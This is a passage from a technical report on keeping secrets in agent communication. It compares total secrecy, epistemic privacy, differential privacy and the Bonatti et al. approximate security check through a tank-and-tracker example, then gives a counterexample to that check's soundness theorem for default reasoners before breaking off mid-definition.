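### Total secrecy

Halpern and O'Neill extend the idea from single messages to whole systems. Under their strongest condition, total secrecy, every state that *b* can be in is compatible with every state that *a* can be in. Write $\mathcal{K}_b(x)$ for the set of situations that *b* cannot tell apart from situation $x$, and $\mathcal{K}_a(y)$ likewise for *a*. Then *a* maintains total secrecy with respect to *b* if, for all situations $x$ and $y$ of the system,

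$$\mathcal{K}_b(x) \cap \mathcal{K}_a(y) \neq \varnothing.$$

Halpern and O'Neill remark that total secrecy is too strong to be useful for almost any imaginable system, partly because it protects everything about *a*'s state. A tracker that has received a message from the tank can rule out every state in which the tank sent nothing. Even the one-time pad fails to provide total secrecy, since a tracker that hears 1 can rule out every state of the tank in which $s$ and $k$ are equal. A clock that both agents can read also breaks it, because at noon the tracker can rule out the tank's one o'clock states.

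They therefore define a version for part of the state. We choose a function $f$ of *a*'s state, such as its location, and require only that *b* can never rule out any value of $f$. The pad passes this test when $f$ is the secret bit. But a system can also pass the test and still give the secret away in practice. Suppose the coin lands on 0 in 99 tosses out of 100, so that $c$ almost always equals $s$. A tracker that starts with a 50 per cent belief that $s$ is 1 and hears 1 raises that belief to 99 per cent, although it still cannot rule out either value. Halpern and O'Neill point out that such examples are easy to construct, and they define a probabilistic version to deal with them.

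Total secrecy about location has the same fault as the naive rule, because the tank fails the condition if the command centre ever tells the tracker the tank's region. Total secrecy therefore holds only if the other agent never knows much. A guarantee that doesn't depend on what third parties tell *b* has to compare *b*'s beliefs with and without *a*'s answer, and it has to hold for every set of beliefs that *b* might start from.

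### Answers that raise nobody's confidence

*Epistemic privacy* (Evfimievski, Fagin and Woodruff, 2008) considers an auditor who checks whether a database's answer to a past query could have led to a breach. It defines a secret $A$ as private when a user learns $B$ if no user can gain confidence in $A$ by learning $B$. The auditor can assume that users' priors belong to a restricted set. Without that assumption, the guarantee requires no knowledge of what the user believes.

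Let $\Omega$ be the set of all possible situations. Treat the secret $A$ as the set of situations in which it is true, and the answer $B$ as the set of situations in which the answer is true. The requirement is that

$$P(A \mid B) \le P(A) \quad \text{for every prior } P \text{ with } P(B) > 0.$$

An answer meets it in exactly two cases:

$$A \cap B = \varnothing \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \cup B = \Omega.$$

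In the case on the left, the answer contradicts the secret. In the case on the right, the answer is true whenever the secret is false, so it rules out only situations in which the secret holds.

Only these two cases give the guarantee. Suppose an answer fits neither. Then the secret and the answer are both true in one situation and both false in another. A receiver whose prior puts one half on each situation starts out 50 per cent confident in the secret. The answer rules out the second situation, so the receiver becomes certain of the secret.

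Both kinds of answer are safe because neither can raise any agent's confidence in the secret. If the answer contradicts the secret, that confidence drops to zero. If the answer excludes only situations in $A$, where the secret holds, confidence changes from its prior value $p$ to $(p - q)/(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the prior probability of the excluded situations. The new value is never more than $p$.

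An answer of the form "if the secret is true, then so is $C$" passes, whatever $C$ is. Suppose the only secret is that the tank is at the support centre, and the tank says, "If I am at the support centre, I need a repair." This rules out only the case in which the tank is there and needs no repair. If a tracker thought all four combinations of place and repair equally likely, three remain, and its confidence that the tank is at the support centre falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The tracker still learns something from the answer, because its confidence that the tank needs a repair rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

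These answers also stay safe when combined. If two answers each exclude only situations in which the secret holds, so do the two together. The moving tank's speed, bearing and old position are dangerous only in combination, but this can't happen with answers that pass the unrestricted test for one fixed secret. The order of disclosures doesn't matter either. Whatever the command centre tells the tracker later, the tracker ends up no more confident of the secret than that information alone would have made it, provided the information doesn't depend on the tank's answer. Data security doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only what *b* can infer at the moment of the answer.

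The criterion is one-sided, however. Evfimievski and colleagues state that a loss of confidence in the secret is not a violation, so an answer that proves the secret false always passes. This is reasonable if the secret is that a patient has a certain disease and the patient doesn't mind people knowing that he is healthy. It fails for the tank, because the tank's list contains every possible location, and evidence against one location is evidence for the others. No informative answer passes for the whole list. An informative answer excludes at least one situation and leaves at least one open. If the two differ in location, a receiver that gave each a probability of one half becomes certain of a location. If no such pair exists, every situation that remains has the same location, and the answer reveals it.

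The one-sidedness causes trouble even with a single secret, once the tank has a policy of answering. A receiver's confidence before a yes-or-no question is the average of its confidence after each answer, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is:

$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B).$$

If "yes" would lower the tracker's confidence in the secret, "no" must raise it. Suppose the tracker asks the tank, "Is it true that if you are at the support centre, you need a repair?" "Yes" is safe, but "no" means that the tank is there and needs no repair. The tank can safely answer only when the answer is "yes", and if the tracker knows this rule, a refusal reveals as much as a "no". An agent deciding whether to reply must therefore consider what a refusal would reveal, while an auditor reviewing an answer already given can ignore this problem.

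The guarantee is also narrower than the definition of data security. It holds whatever the receiver knows, but only if the receiver updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The conditions that Bonatti and colleagues place on an inference relation allow reasoners that break those rules, such as a tracker that reasons normally until it stores the fact "the radio is working" and then concludes that the tank is at (5, 5). For any fact the tank could send, some possible reasoner would infer a secret from it. Even the one-time pad doesn't prevent this, since a tracker could infer a location from a random bit. If the tank knows nothing about how the tracker reasons, only silence is certain to be data secure.

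Restricting the priors allows the auditor to approve more answers. If the auditor can assume that users regard the database's records as independent of one another, an answer about one patient's record does not change their confidence about another patient, although the same answer fails the unrestricted test. The restriction can also make the test easier to compute. Evfimievski and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several families of priors, including the independent ones, and prove that for certain other families no efficient test exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. But the restriction adds an assumption about the receiver, and the check is only sound if that assumption holds. In the tank example, an auditor who assumed that the tracker regards fuel and location as independent would approve the report that leaks.

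### Why useful answers can always reveal a secret

Dwork and Naor prove that blurring the answers, for example by adding random noise, does not escape these results as long as the answers remain useful. They start from a goal that Dalenius set for statistical databases in 1977, that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from the database that they could not learn without it.

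Their example is a database that gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark alone reveals fairly little about her height, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height. This breach does not depend on whether Terry Gross is in the database, which Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, calls contrary to intuition.

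The general theorem compares two parties. An adversary sees the database's output and a piece of auxiliary information, and a simulator sees only the auxiliary information. Both know the probability distribution from which the database was drawn. Each of them tries to produce a string that counts as a privacy breach. The useful content of the output is a string of bits $w$, the answers to questions that the user is supposed to be able to ask. For a secret that is $\ell$ bits long, Dwork and Naor assume the following:

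- The useful answers are hard to predict. Even the likeliest value of $w$ has a probability of at most $2^{-(3\ell + \Upsilon)}$, where $\Upsilon$ is a safety margin.
- A secret of length $\ell$ nearly always exists. The chance that the database has none is at most $\gamma$.
- The output is safe by itself. Without auxiliary information, nobody can turn it into a breach with a probability of more than a small number $\mu$.

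They then construct auxiliary information for which the adversary's chance of success exceeds the simulator's by at least

$$1 - (\gamma + \mu + \eta + 2^{-\ell}),$$

where $\eta$ is a small error from one step of the construction. If $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $\eta$ are each 1 per cent and the secret is 20 bits long, the gap is about 97 percentage points.

The proof uses the useful answer as the key of a one-time pad. In the tank example, let the secret bit $y$ be whether the tank is at the support centre, and let $w$ be whether its fuel is low. Suppose the tracker considers the two independent and gives low fuel a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows both bits tells the tracker $y \oplus w$. A result of 0 means that the tank is at the support centre if and only if its fuel is low. The tracker learns nothing about the location from this, for the same reason that it learned nothing from the encrypted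 radio message. But when the tank reports its fuel level, it reveals the key $w$, and the tracker can compute $y$.

After the hint, the tracker thinks the agent is either at the support centre with low fuel or elsewhere with enough. This is the half-and-half prior under which informative answers fail the unrestricted test. Dwork and Naor show that a receiver can arrive at such a prior through a hint that reveals nothing by itself, and that the attack works despite noise.

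For longer secrets, the useful answers may be hard to predict without being uniformly random, so the attack uses a standard randomness extractor to distil $\ell$ almost perfectly random bits $r$ from $w$. The hint is then $y \oplus r$, together with the seed needed to repeat the extraction. If the output is noisy, the user sees a version of $w$ with some bits wrong, but an extractor with error correction recovers the same $r$ from any version that is close enough. The attack takes little computation if the secret is easy to find from the raw data.

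Dwork and Naor warn against reading too much into this. They show only that one "arguably contrived" adversary exists for each useful mechanism, and its informant must already know the data. They conclude that a useful mechanism cannot prevent every disclosure when the user may have auxiliary information. This partly supports Bonatti and colleagues, since an answering agent that wants to be useful can't make what the receiver already knows irrelevant. The result doesn't establish how often a receiver has the information needed to infer the secret. In the tank example, though, that information is quite ordinary, because a tracker that handles supplies would naturally associate low fuel with a visit to the support centre.

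### Differential privacy

Dwork and McSherry responded to the impossibility by promising a person that the outcome will be almost as likely whether or not her data are in the database. They no longer promise that nobody will learn her secret from it.

Two data sets are neighbours if one consists of the other plus at most one additional record. A randomised mechanism $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D_1$ and $D_2$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

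$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D_2) \in S].$$

The definition involves only the mechanism and the data sets, not the receiver. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the closer the two probabilities must be.

Suppose $e^\varepsilon = 2$ and a clinic publishes how many patients it has treated for some illness. It adds a random integer $k$ to the true count, with probability $\tfrac13 \cdot 2^{-|k|}$. The published figure is exactly right a third of the time and within two of the true count five times in six. If one patient joins or leaves the data, the true count changes by one, and the probability of each published figure exactly doubles or halves.

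Now suppose an insurer knows that 40 other people are in the data and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ruth is too. The clinic publishes 43. If Ruth is not in the data, the noise was 3, which has a probability of 1/24. If she is, the noise was 2, which has a probability of 1/12. The figure is twice as likely if she is there, so the insurer's odds go from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 9, and its new probability is

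$$\frac{2}{2 + 9} \approx 18\%.$$

No published figure can raise the probability any higher. A figure of 40 or below halves the odds, which lowers the probability to 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent.

This bound covers whether Ruth is in the data. If the insurer already knows that she is and wants to learn something in her record, it has to compare two data sets that differ in that record. Changing a record takes a removal and an addition, so the factor is $2 \times 2 = 4$, and a prior of 10 per cent can rise to 4/13, or about 31 per cent. The bound also loosens as the clinic answers more questions. If it publishes a second count with fresh noise, the factors multiply again. A mechanism with a fixed $\varepsilon$ therefore can't keep answering indefinitely without adding more noise to each answer.

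In the height example, the average height of Lithuanian women is nearly the same with or without any one woman's data, so a differentially private mechanism can publish it quite accurately. Anyone who has heard the remark about Terry Gross then learns her approximate height. Dwork and Naor accept that a bad disclosure can still occur. The guarantee is that the presence of a person's data will not cause the disclosure, and that the person could not have prevented it by staying out. Dwork therefore describes differential privacy as a measure of the *increased* risk that a person incurs by taking part.

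Under differential privacy, as under data security, a party is responsible only for its own contribution. But data security compares the receiver before an answer with the receiver after it, whereas differential privacy compares the answer with the one the mechanism would have given without one person's record. This makes differential privacy suitable for totals over many people but nearly useless for the tank's own fuel report, where there is only one record. Suppose the tank reports "low" or "not low", and each report may be at most twice as likely under one fuel level as under the other. Then the tank can tell the truth at most two times in three, and the tracker would send many fuel trucks to tanks that don't need fuel. A command centre could publish how many tanks in a large army are low on fuel with much less loss of accuracy.

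### Correlated records

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that no method can provide both privacy and useful answers without assumptions about how the data came about. They dispute two claims that people have often made because the definition of differential privacy does not mention the receiver. The first is that differential privacy makes no assumptions about the data, and the second is that it protects a person even from an attacker who knows every record but hers.

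The difficulty arises when one person's record carries information about other people's. Imagine a household of ten and an illness so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. The data set has one record for each member who is ill. A receiver knows about the contagion and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the household is infected. It asks how many members are ill and gets an answer with the same noise as the clinic's, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with a factor of 2. But the true count is either 0 or 10, and any published figure of 10 or more is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely if the household is infected. The receiver's probability that a given member is ill goes from 10 per cent to

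$$\frac{1024}{1024 + 9} \approx 99\%.$$

If the household is infected, the chance of such a figure is two in three. The calculation is consistent with Dwork and Naor's bound for groups, in which the factor for $c$ people can be as large as $e^{\varepsilon c}$. They say that this may be tolerable for small groups, but that protection should be expected to break down as groups grow. The objection is that when people's data are correlated, one person's secret is protected only as well as a group's.

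The case also undermines the idea that an attacker who knows all the other records is the worst one. An attacker who knows that the nine others are ill already knows about the tenth, and so learns nothing new from the published figure. The receiver who knew only that the illness is contagious learned almost everything.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala give an example from social networks. If Bob joins a network, he may introduce his friends to one another, and their links remain after someone deletes Bob's record. Comparing the data with and without that record then misses part of what his participation changed. What counts as his participation depends on how the network grew, so they think an assumption about that growth is necessary.

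*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) argues that differential privacy needs no assumption of independence if we read it as a claim about causes. The definition limits how much one person's data *affect* the output, not how much the output is *associated* with facts about her. If one member of the household withdraws her record, the true count falls from 10 to 9, and the probability of a figure of 10 or more falls from 2/3 to 1/3, which is within the promised factor of 2. A receiver who sees such a figure will still conclude that she is ill, but her own record contributed little to that conclusion. Assumptions about correlation become necessary only when we want to limit how much the answer changes a receiver's belief. The paper suggests that the view that differential privacy works only with assumptions comes from wanting this limit.

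Kasiviswanathan and Smith's semantic privacy is a guarantee about beliefs that avoids those assumptions. It compares what the receiver concludes from the actual output with what it would have concluded had the person's data been left out. They prove that this property is closely related to differential privacy, and it holds whatever background knowledge the receiver has. Both conclusions are drawn after seeing an output, so the receiver's prior belief is not the standard of comparison.

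The reply is correct about what the definition guarantees, but it doesn't give the household what it wanted. Han and Wang call the inference from other people's records non-independent reasoning, and observe that differential privacy rests on the assumption that it isn't a violation. If it always were one, research would be impossible. A study that links smoking to cancer raises everyone's estimate of a known smoker's risk, whether or not that smoker took part. But the ten relatives have a complaint that the smoker lacks, because the figure came from their own records and not from a general law. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* leaves open whether protecting such collective facts is a matter of privacy or of some other value. The answer hardly matters to an agent with a list of secrets. If the tracker must not learn the location, the agent has failed once the tracker learns it,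 even if one particular record made little difference.

One limit on the change from prior to posterior does hold for every prior, but it is weak. *Differential Privacy: General Inferential Limits via Intervals of Measures* (Bailie and Gong, 2023) derives limits on what anyone can infer from differentially private output. Under very mild conditions, these limits hold for any prior and any account of how the data arose. The group bound shows why such limits can be loose. The household's data set can contain or lack each of ten fixed records, so any two versions of it differ by at most ten additions or removals. No output can therefore change the odds of any secret about the household's records by a factor of more than $2^{10}$, and the contagious illness reaches that limit. If the contents of the records could vary too, the limit would be higher. To bring the factor for all ten members together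 down to 2, the clinic would need about ten times as much noise, and the typical error would be about as large as the number of people in the household.

Designers who find this loss too great may want to rely on the receiver's ignorance, as *Statistical Privacy* (2025) does. An attacker who knows every entry but one can subtract them from a total to find the last one, so protecting against such an attacker generally requires distorting the answers heavily. Real attackers mostly know less, and their uncertainty about the other entries provides some of the protection that added noise would. But the household receiver also knew less, and it learned more because of the correlation it believed in. A designer who reduces the noise on the assumption that the receiver knows little therefore has to specify what the receiver does know, including which facts it believes are correlated.

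## Bounding what the other agent knows from below and above

An agent has to assume something about what the receiver knows, unless it gives only answers that are harmless regardless of that knowledge. The approximate check in *Secure Agents* uses bounds instead of an exact picture. The tank needs an underestimate of the secrets that the tracker can infer before the answer, and an overestimate of the secrets that the answer could newly let the tracker infer. The tank answers only if every secret in the overestimate is also in the underestimate.

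To see why this is enough, write $V$ for the secrets that the tracker can really infer before the answer and $V'$ for those it can infer afterwards. Data security requires $V' \subseteq V$. The tank knows neither set, but suppose it has an underestimate $U$ and an overestimate $W$ such that

$$U \subseteq V \qquad \text{and} \qquad V' \setminus V \subseteq W,$$

where $V' \setminus V$ is the set of newly inferable secrets. If $W \subseteq U$, then any newly inferable secret is in $W$, so it is in $U$, so it is in $V$, and it was not new after all. Hence there are none.

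Bonatti and colleagues describe this as deciding by the worst case, in which the tracker can infer the least before the answer and learns the most from it.

### Why an all-knowing tracker is not the worst case

The cautious assumption in security is usually that the opponent knows everything relevant, but under data security that assumption would let the tank answer every question. If the tracker can already infer every secret on the list, $V$ is the whole list and no answer can enlarge it.

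The fuel report shows that the danger doesn't always grow as the tracker knows more. Suppose again that each region has one support centre and the tracker knows its coordinates.

| What the tracker has before the answer | What it infers from low fuel | Does the answer add a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither region nor location | That the tank is at some support centre | No |
| The region only | The tank's location | Yes |
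| The region and the location | The location, which it already had | No |

A tank that doesn't know which row it is in has to guard against the middle one. So it should assume that the tracker has any fact it could combine with the answer, unless the tank can rule this out. It should also assume that the tracker can't yet infer the secret, unless the tank is certain that it can. The two assumptions need not fit any single tracker, because the tank uses one for the time before the answer and the other for the time after it.

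Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, report a similar reversal for programs whose security policy changes while they run. A program may be secure against an attacker with perfect recall but not against a weaker attacker. Ahmadian and Balliu, in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, explain this with the example of a film service. Alice watches a film while she has a subscription. After the subscription expires, the policy forbids her the film, but the program shows it to her again. She learns nothing from the second showing if she remembers the film, but if she has forgotten it, she learns it again at a time when the policy forbids it.

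The condition behind this verdict uses sets of possibilities, so a larger set means less knowledge. Let $k$ be the set of situations that the attacker considers possible before an output, and $k'$ the set it considers possible afterwards. Let $p$ be the set of situations that the current policy does not allow it to rule out. The condition is

$$p \cap k \subseteq k'.$$

The condition is that the output must not rule out a situation that the policy protects and that the attacker still considered possible. Once the subscription has ended, $p$ contains every film. If Alice remembers the film she saw, $k$ and $k'$ both contain only that film, and the condition holds. If she has forgotten, $k$ contains every film and $k'$ contains one, so the condition fails. According to Ahmadian and Balliu, Askarov and Chong therefore require the condition to hold for all attackers, including those with perfect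 recall and those with bounded memory. Data security similarly applies its requirement "for every $h_b$", including any possible history after which the tracker has deleted something it once knew.

The two criteria still differ over facts that reveal a secret only in combination. In another example from Ahmadian and Balliu, Eve is allowed to see the salaries of Alice and Bob, but the program shows her only the average. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve Bob's salary. If the average is 50 and Bob earns 40, Eve can now work out that Alice earns 60. The condition accepts this because the policy allows Eve to learn Bob's salary, and $p \cap k$ already contains just the one situation in which Bob earns 40 and the average is 50. Data security would reject it if Alice's salary were on the list, since Eve could not infer that salary until she saw Bob's.

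Ahmadian and Balliu trace the problem to the change of policy. They call a change inconsistent if it forbids knowledge that an attacker with perfect recall already has, since no policy can remove that knowledge. They require every change to be consistent and the attacker never to know more than the current policy allows. They prove that, under these requirements, a program that is secure against an attacker with perfect recall is also secure against one that forgets its earlier observations whenever the policy changes, so forgetting no longer makes an attacker more dangerous.

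But the tank can't adopt this solution. Testing whether a change is consistent requires computing what the attacker knows, and in Ahmadian and Balliu's model all of that knowledge comes from the program's own outputs. The command centre may have told the tracker the location, which would make the tank's list inconsistent in their sense, and the tank would have no way to notice.

### What the tank has to estimate

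To derive the two bounds from what it can see, the tank needs estimates of the tracker's history, stored facts and reasoning, and a version of its own list of secrets in the terms it uses for the tracker. Bonatti and colleagues define *correct* separately for each of these, but in every case it means that any error is on the safe side.

| Part of the approximation | When it is correct |
|---|---|
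| Description of the tracker's history | It fits every possible tracker history that is compatible with the tank's own history. |
| List of secrets | Every real secret has a counterpart on it, and every term that might stand for a real secret is on it. |
| Necessary facts | The tracker has them in its store after every history that fits the description. |
| Possible facts | They include everything that the tracker has in its store after at least one such history. |
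| New facts | They include everything that the latest event may have added to the store, alone or together with older facts. |
| Underestimate of inference | The tracker really draws each listed conclusion, whatever else it has stored. |
| Overestimate of inference | It covers every way in which stored facts can cause the tracker to infer a secret. |

**History.** The tank can always get a correct description of the tracker's history from its own record by keeping the messages the two have exchanged and leaving everything else open. Every compatible history fits this description by construction, so the tank needs no knowledge of the tracker. The tank may also use a more specific description, such as "the tracker has at some point received the list of soldiers from the command centre", but this is correct only if *every* possible tracker history that fits the exchange contains that message.

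**Language.** The tank describes the tracker's facts in its own terms, which may differ from the tracker's. In the example, the tank expects the tracker to store a tank's "status", but the tracker's term is "repair needed". The difference is harmless as long as the two terms correspond. A fact for which the tank has no term, such as the distance between two tanks, is left out of the comparison.

Such a gap means that a correct overestimate must attribute more consequences to the remaining terms. Suppose the tracker could infer the location from low fuel together with a distance. The tank can express that combination only as "low fuel", so a correct overestimate would have to list the location as a consequence of low fuel alone. A designer who has never heard of the distances is unlikely to do this. Bonatti and colleagues rule out the worst case by requiring the tank to have a term for every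 secret, because otherwise it could miss a violation.

The estimate of the tracker's store consists of sets of facts rather than single facts, because a secret may follow only from several facts together. Suppose the tank has terms for three facts the tracker might store, namely the fuel level, the list of soldiers and the location. Before any answer, no facts are necessary and all seven non-empty sets are possible. When the tank reports low fuel, the four sets that contain the fuel level become new, including the one that combines it with a location the tracker may have stored hours earlier. Low fuel also becomes necessary if the tracker is sure to believe the tank. Otherwise, the set of necessary facts has to stay empty.

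So when the tank is unsure, it should list too few facts as necessary and too many as possible or new. The check uses only the necessary and new facts. The possible facts serve as an outer limit, since every necessary or new fact must also be possible.

**Inference.** The tank sees only parts of the tracker's store, so it needs to know what follows from a part whatever the rest may be. A set of facts $C$ *supports* a conclusion $f$ if the tracker concludes $f$ from every set of facts that includes $C$:

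$$C \vdash_b f \iff f \in Cn_b(X) \text{ for every set } X \text{ in } b\text{'s fact language with } C \subseteq X.$$

A correct underestimate of inference lists only conclusions that the facts support in this sense. In the simplest one, the tracker concludes only the facts it has stored. This is correct for any tracker, as long as each of the tank's terms stands for only one of the tracker's facts.

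The overestimate is harder to get right because it has to connect each secret with the answer that revealed it. Suppose the tank also wants to keep the list of soldiers from the tracker. It reports low fuel, and one of the new sets contains both the fuel level and the list, so the list follows trivially from that set. A check that counted everything that follows from new sets would then refuse the fuel report for revealing the list, even though the report has nothing to do with the soldiers.

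Bonatti and colleagues avoid this with a definition of cause. A set of facts causes a conclusion if it supports the conclusion and no smaller part of it does:

$$\mathrm{Causes}(C, f) \iff C \vdash_b f \text{ and } C' \nvdash_b f \text{ for every } C' \subsetneq C.$$

The fuel level and the list of soldiers together don't count as a cause of the tracker inferring the list, because the list alone is enough. A correct overestimate must cover every cause of every secret and may leave out everything else. If the tracker's only inference is from low fuel to the support centre, the overestimate lists that location as a consequence of low fuel, and each single fact as a consequence of itself. It need not list the soldiers as a consequence of any larger set of facts.

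This definition also keeps the paradox of the silent tank from coming back. If the command centre tells the tracker the location, the tracker infers the location from that fact. But the fact is no longer new when the tank later reports its ammunition, so the check does not attribute the inference to the tank.

### Two answers put to the check

With these parts, the check takes the following form. Let $h$ be the tank's history before the answer $e$, write $\mathrm{Nec}(h)$ and $\mathrm{New}(h \cdot e)$ for the necessary sets before the answer and the new sets after it, and write $UCn$ and $OCn$ for the two estimates of inference. Then

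$$U = \text{secrets in } UCn(C) \text{ for some } C \in \mathrm{Nec}(h),$$

$$W = \text{secrets in } OCn(C) \text{ for some } C \in \mathrm{New}(h \cdot e),$$

and the tank may send the answer if $U \supseteq W$.

In the simple version of the fuel report, the tracker infers the location from low fuel alone. The tank has sent the tracker nothing so far and knows of no other source. Nothing is necessary, so $U$ is empty. If the tank reported low fuel, "low fuel" by itself would be one of the new sets, and the overestimate lists the location as its consequence. $W$ therefore contains the location but $U$ doesn't, so the tank refuses to send the report.

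The tank would also refuse if the command centre had in fact sent the tracker the location, but not in every possible history. The exact criterion blocks the report in that case too.

Now suppose the tracker asks for the list of soldiers, which is also secret. The tank believes that the command centre has already sent the list and that the tracker does not forget such lists. The list is therefore necessary before the answer, and $U$ contains it. Each of the new sets contains the list, the overestimate gives the list as a consequence of itself, and $W$ contains only the list. $U$ and $W$ are equal, so the tank may send the list. A tracker that already has the list stores nothing new when it receives it again, so a tighter estimate would have no new sets, but an estimate with too many new sets is still correct.

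In the same situation, the tank is still not allowed to report low fuel. $U$ would contain the list of soldiers and $W$ the location, and the other agent's knowledge of one secret doesn't justify revealing another.

The example is about what the tank believes, and the verdict on the soldiers is safe only if that belief meets the stricter standard for descriptions of the history. It would meet that standard if, for instance, the tracker's program never contacted a tank before receiving the lists of soldiers from the command centre. If the program sometimes contacts a tank first, then in some possible history the tracker first hears of the soldiers from the tank's answer.

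The check can refuse a harmless answer even if the tank has a perfect description of the system, because the two bounds come from different pictures of the tracker and do not record which facts come together. In the version where the tracker needs both the region and the fuel level, suppose that the command centre always sends the region and the location in one message and that the tracker deletes nothing. The tracker then has both or neither, so the middle row of the table never occurs and the fuel report is data secure. But the location is not necessary, since there are histories without the message, so $U$ does not contain it. The region is possible, since there are histories with the message. Region and low fuel together are therefore a new set that causes the tracker to infer the location, and $W$ contains the location. The tank refuses to report its fuel level in order to guard against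 a tracker that has the region without the location, although no such tracker can exist.

### Why a correct approximation is enough

Bonatti and colleagues state in Theorem 6.1 that if every part of the approximation is correct, then any history that passes the check at each answer is data secure. In this report's terms, the check is conditionally sound.

The proof shows that the check would have detected any leak. The version here assumes that the tank and the tracker use the same terms, while the full proof translates each fact from one language to the other. Suppose the tank gives an answer $e$ that is not data secure. Then there is a possible tracker history $h_b \cdot e$, compatible with the tank's own history, and a secret $f$ that the tracker can infer after the answer but not before it.

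1. The tracker concludes $f$ from its store after the answer: $f \in Cn_b(O_b(h_b \cdot e))$.
2. Some set of facts $C$ in that store causes $f$.
3. $C$ contains at least one fact that was not in the store before the answer. Otherwise the tracker would already have had all of $C$, and because $C$ supports $f$, it would already have concluded $f$.
4. The tank therefore lists $C$ among the new sets, because its estimates of the history and the store are correct.
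5. The overestimate of inference gives $f$ as a consequence of $C$, because it covers every cause of a secret. So $f$ is in $W$.
6. But $f$ is not in $U$. Everything in $U$ follows from facts that the tracker has after every history that fits the tank's description, including $h_b$, and after $h_b$ the tracker could not infer $f$.

So $W$ contains a secret that $U$ lacks, and the check blocks the answer. (Step 6 takes for granted that $h_b$, as the beginning of a possible history, is itself possible.)

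If the tank wrongly believes that the tracker has had the list of soldiers all along, $U$ is too large, and the tank reveals the list. If it wrongly believes that nobody can give the tracker the region, $W$ is too small, and the tank reveals its location. Making $U$ too small or $W$ too large only makes the tank refuse more.

A tank that knows nothing about the tracker can leave $U$ empty, which is always a correct bound. Bonatti and colleagues do this in a version of the check that needs less computation, which they call compact. $W$ has no such default, because a tank with no idea how the tracker reasons is safe only if it stays silent. The tank therefore still has to know something about the tracker. The theorem replaces exact knowledge of the tracker's history, store and reasoning with an upper limit on them, and somebody, usually the designer, has to be certain that the limit holds.

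### Where default reasoning breaks the proof

Most of the proof follows directly from the definitions, but step 2 doesn't. It goes from "the tracker concludes $f$ from its whole store" to "some part of the store causes $f$". To cause $f$, a set of facts has to support it, which means that the tracker would still conclude $f$ whatever other facts we added to the set. The conditions on an inference relation don't guarantee that such a set exists. *Secure Agents* allows default reasoners, which go by what normally holds and can withdraw a conclusion when they learn more.

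When Bonatti and colleagues introduce $\vdash_b$, they remark that it treats a set of facts as part of a store, whereas $Cn_b$ treats the set as the complete store. Step 2 switches from one to the other without comment. They give no example where this switch fails. The counterexample below and the two repairs after it are not theirs.

Let the tracker infer the location from low fuel unless it also knows that the support centre is closed:

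$$Cn_b(X) = \begin{cases} X \cup \{\text{location}\} & \text{if } X \text{ contains ``low fuel'' but not ``centre closed''},\\ X & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This relation meets both conditions from the definition of inference. The tracker concludes everything it has stored. Running the inference a second time adds nothing, because adding the location does not change whether low fuel is present or whether the centre is closed.

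Low fuel does not cause the tracker to infer the location, because the conclusion disappears if we add "centre closed". The same addition defeats every other set of facts that does not already contain the location, so the only cause of the location is the location itself. A correct overestimate of inference has to cover all the causes, and here it can do so by listing each fact as a consequence of itself. It may therefore leave out the step from low fuel to the location.

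Suppose the only two agents are the tracker and the tank. The tracker starts with an empty store and keeps what it receives from the tank. It queries the fuel level, which is low.

- *The real tracker* could infer no secrets before the answer. Afterwards its store is "low fuel", from which it concludes the location. The answer is not data secure.
- *The check* has an empty $U$, because nothing was necessary. The one new set is "low fuel", and the overestimate lists no secret as its consequence. $W$ is empty as well, so the answer passes.

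Every part of the tank's approximation is correct by the definitions, but the secret is still revealed. The theorem is therefore false as stated for arbitrary inference relations.

The definition of support considers every set of facts in the tracker's language, including sets that the tracker will never have in its store. An exception that the tracker could represent, such as the centre being closed, is therefore enough to stop low fuel from counting as a cause, even though nobody in this system ever tells the tracker that the centre is closed. The problem can also arise without explicit exceptions. A tracker with limited time to search its store might find the conclusion when it has ten facts and miss it when it has ten thousand, and then the ten facts would not support the conclusion either.

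The problem comes from using one strict notion of inference for both bounds. It counts a conclusion only if the conclusion would survive every possible addition. This is cautious for the underestimate, because a conclusion that the tracker might withdraw is a poor reason to reveal the secret. But the overestimate should include such conclusions, because they are leaks even if the tracker withdraws them later. The strict notion excludes from the overestimate the conclusions that a default reasoner is most likely to draw, such as the tracker's inference about the support centre.

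A designer who thinks about the tracker's habits will probably list the inference from low fuel anyway, and the check will then block the report. The worked example in *Secure Agents* includes this inference. The counterexample shows only that a designer can meet every requirement in the definitions and still omit the inference, in which case the proof does not cover the design. The counterexample concerns the 1999 report by Bonatti and colleagues. Their 2003 article may use different definitions, and its abstract still describes security as guaranteed "under certain conditions".

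One way to restore step 2 is to require that the tracker's inference be monotone, so that more facts never mean fewer conclusions:

$$X \subseteq Y \;\Rightarrow\; Cn_b(X) \subseteq Cn_b(Y).$$

The tracker's whole store then supports everything it concludes. If the store is finite, we can remove facts one at a time, as long as the rest still supports the secret. When we can't remove any more, the remaining set is a cause. Finiteness matters because a tracker that inferred the location only from infinitely many sightings would still infer it after losing any one of them, so no smallest set would exist. Requiring a finite store is a small restriction because real stores are finite, but requiring monotone inference is a large one because it excludes the default reasoners that the framework was meant to admit.

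The other repair keeps default reasoners and changes the definition of a cause. Say that $C$ supports $f$ *within* a store $X$ if the tracker concludes $f$ from every set that lies between $C$ and $X$:

$$f \in Cn_b(Y) \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ with } C \subseteq Y \subseteq X.$$

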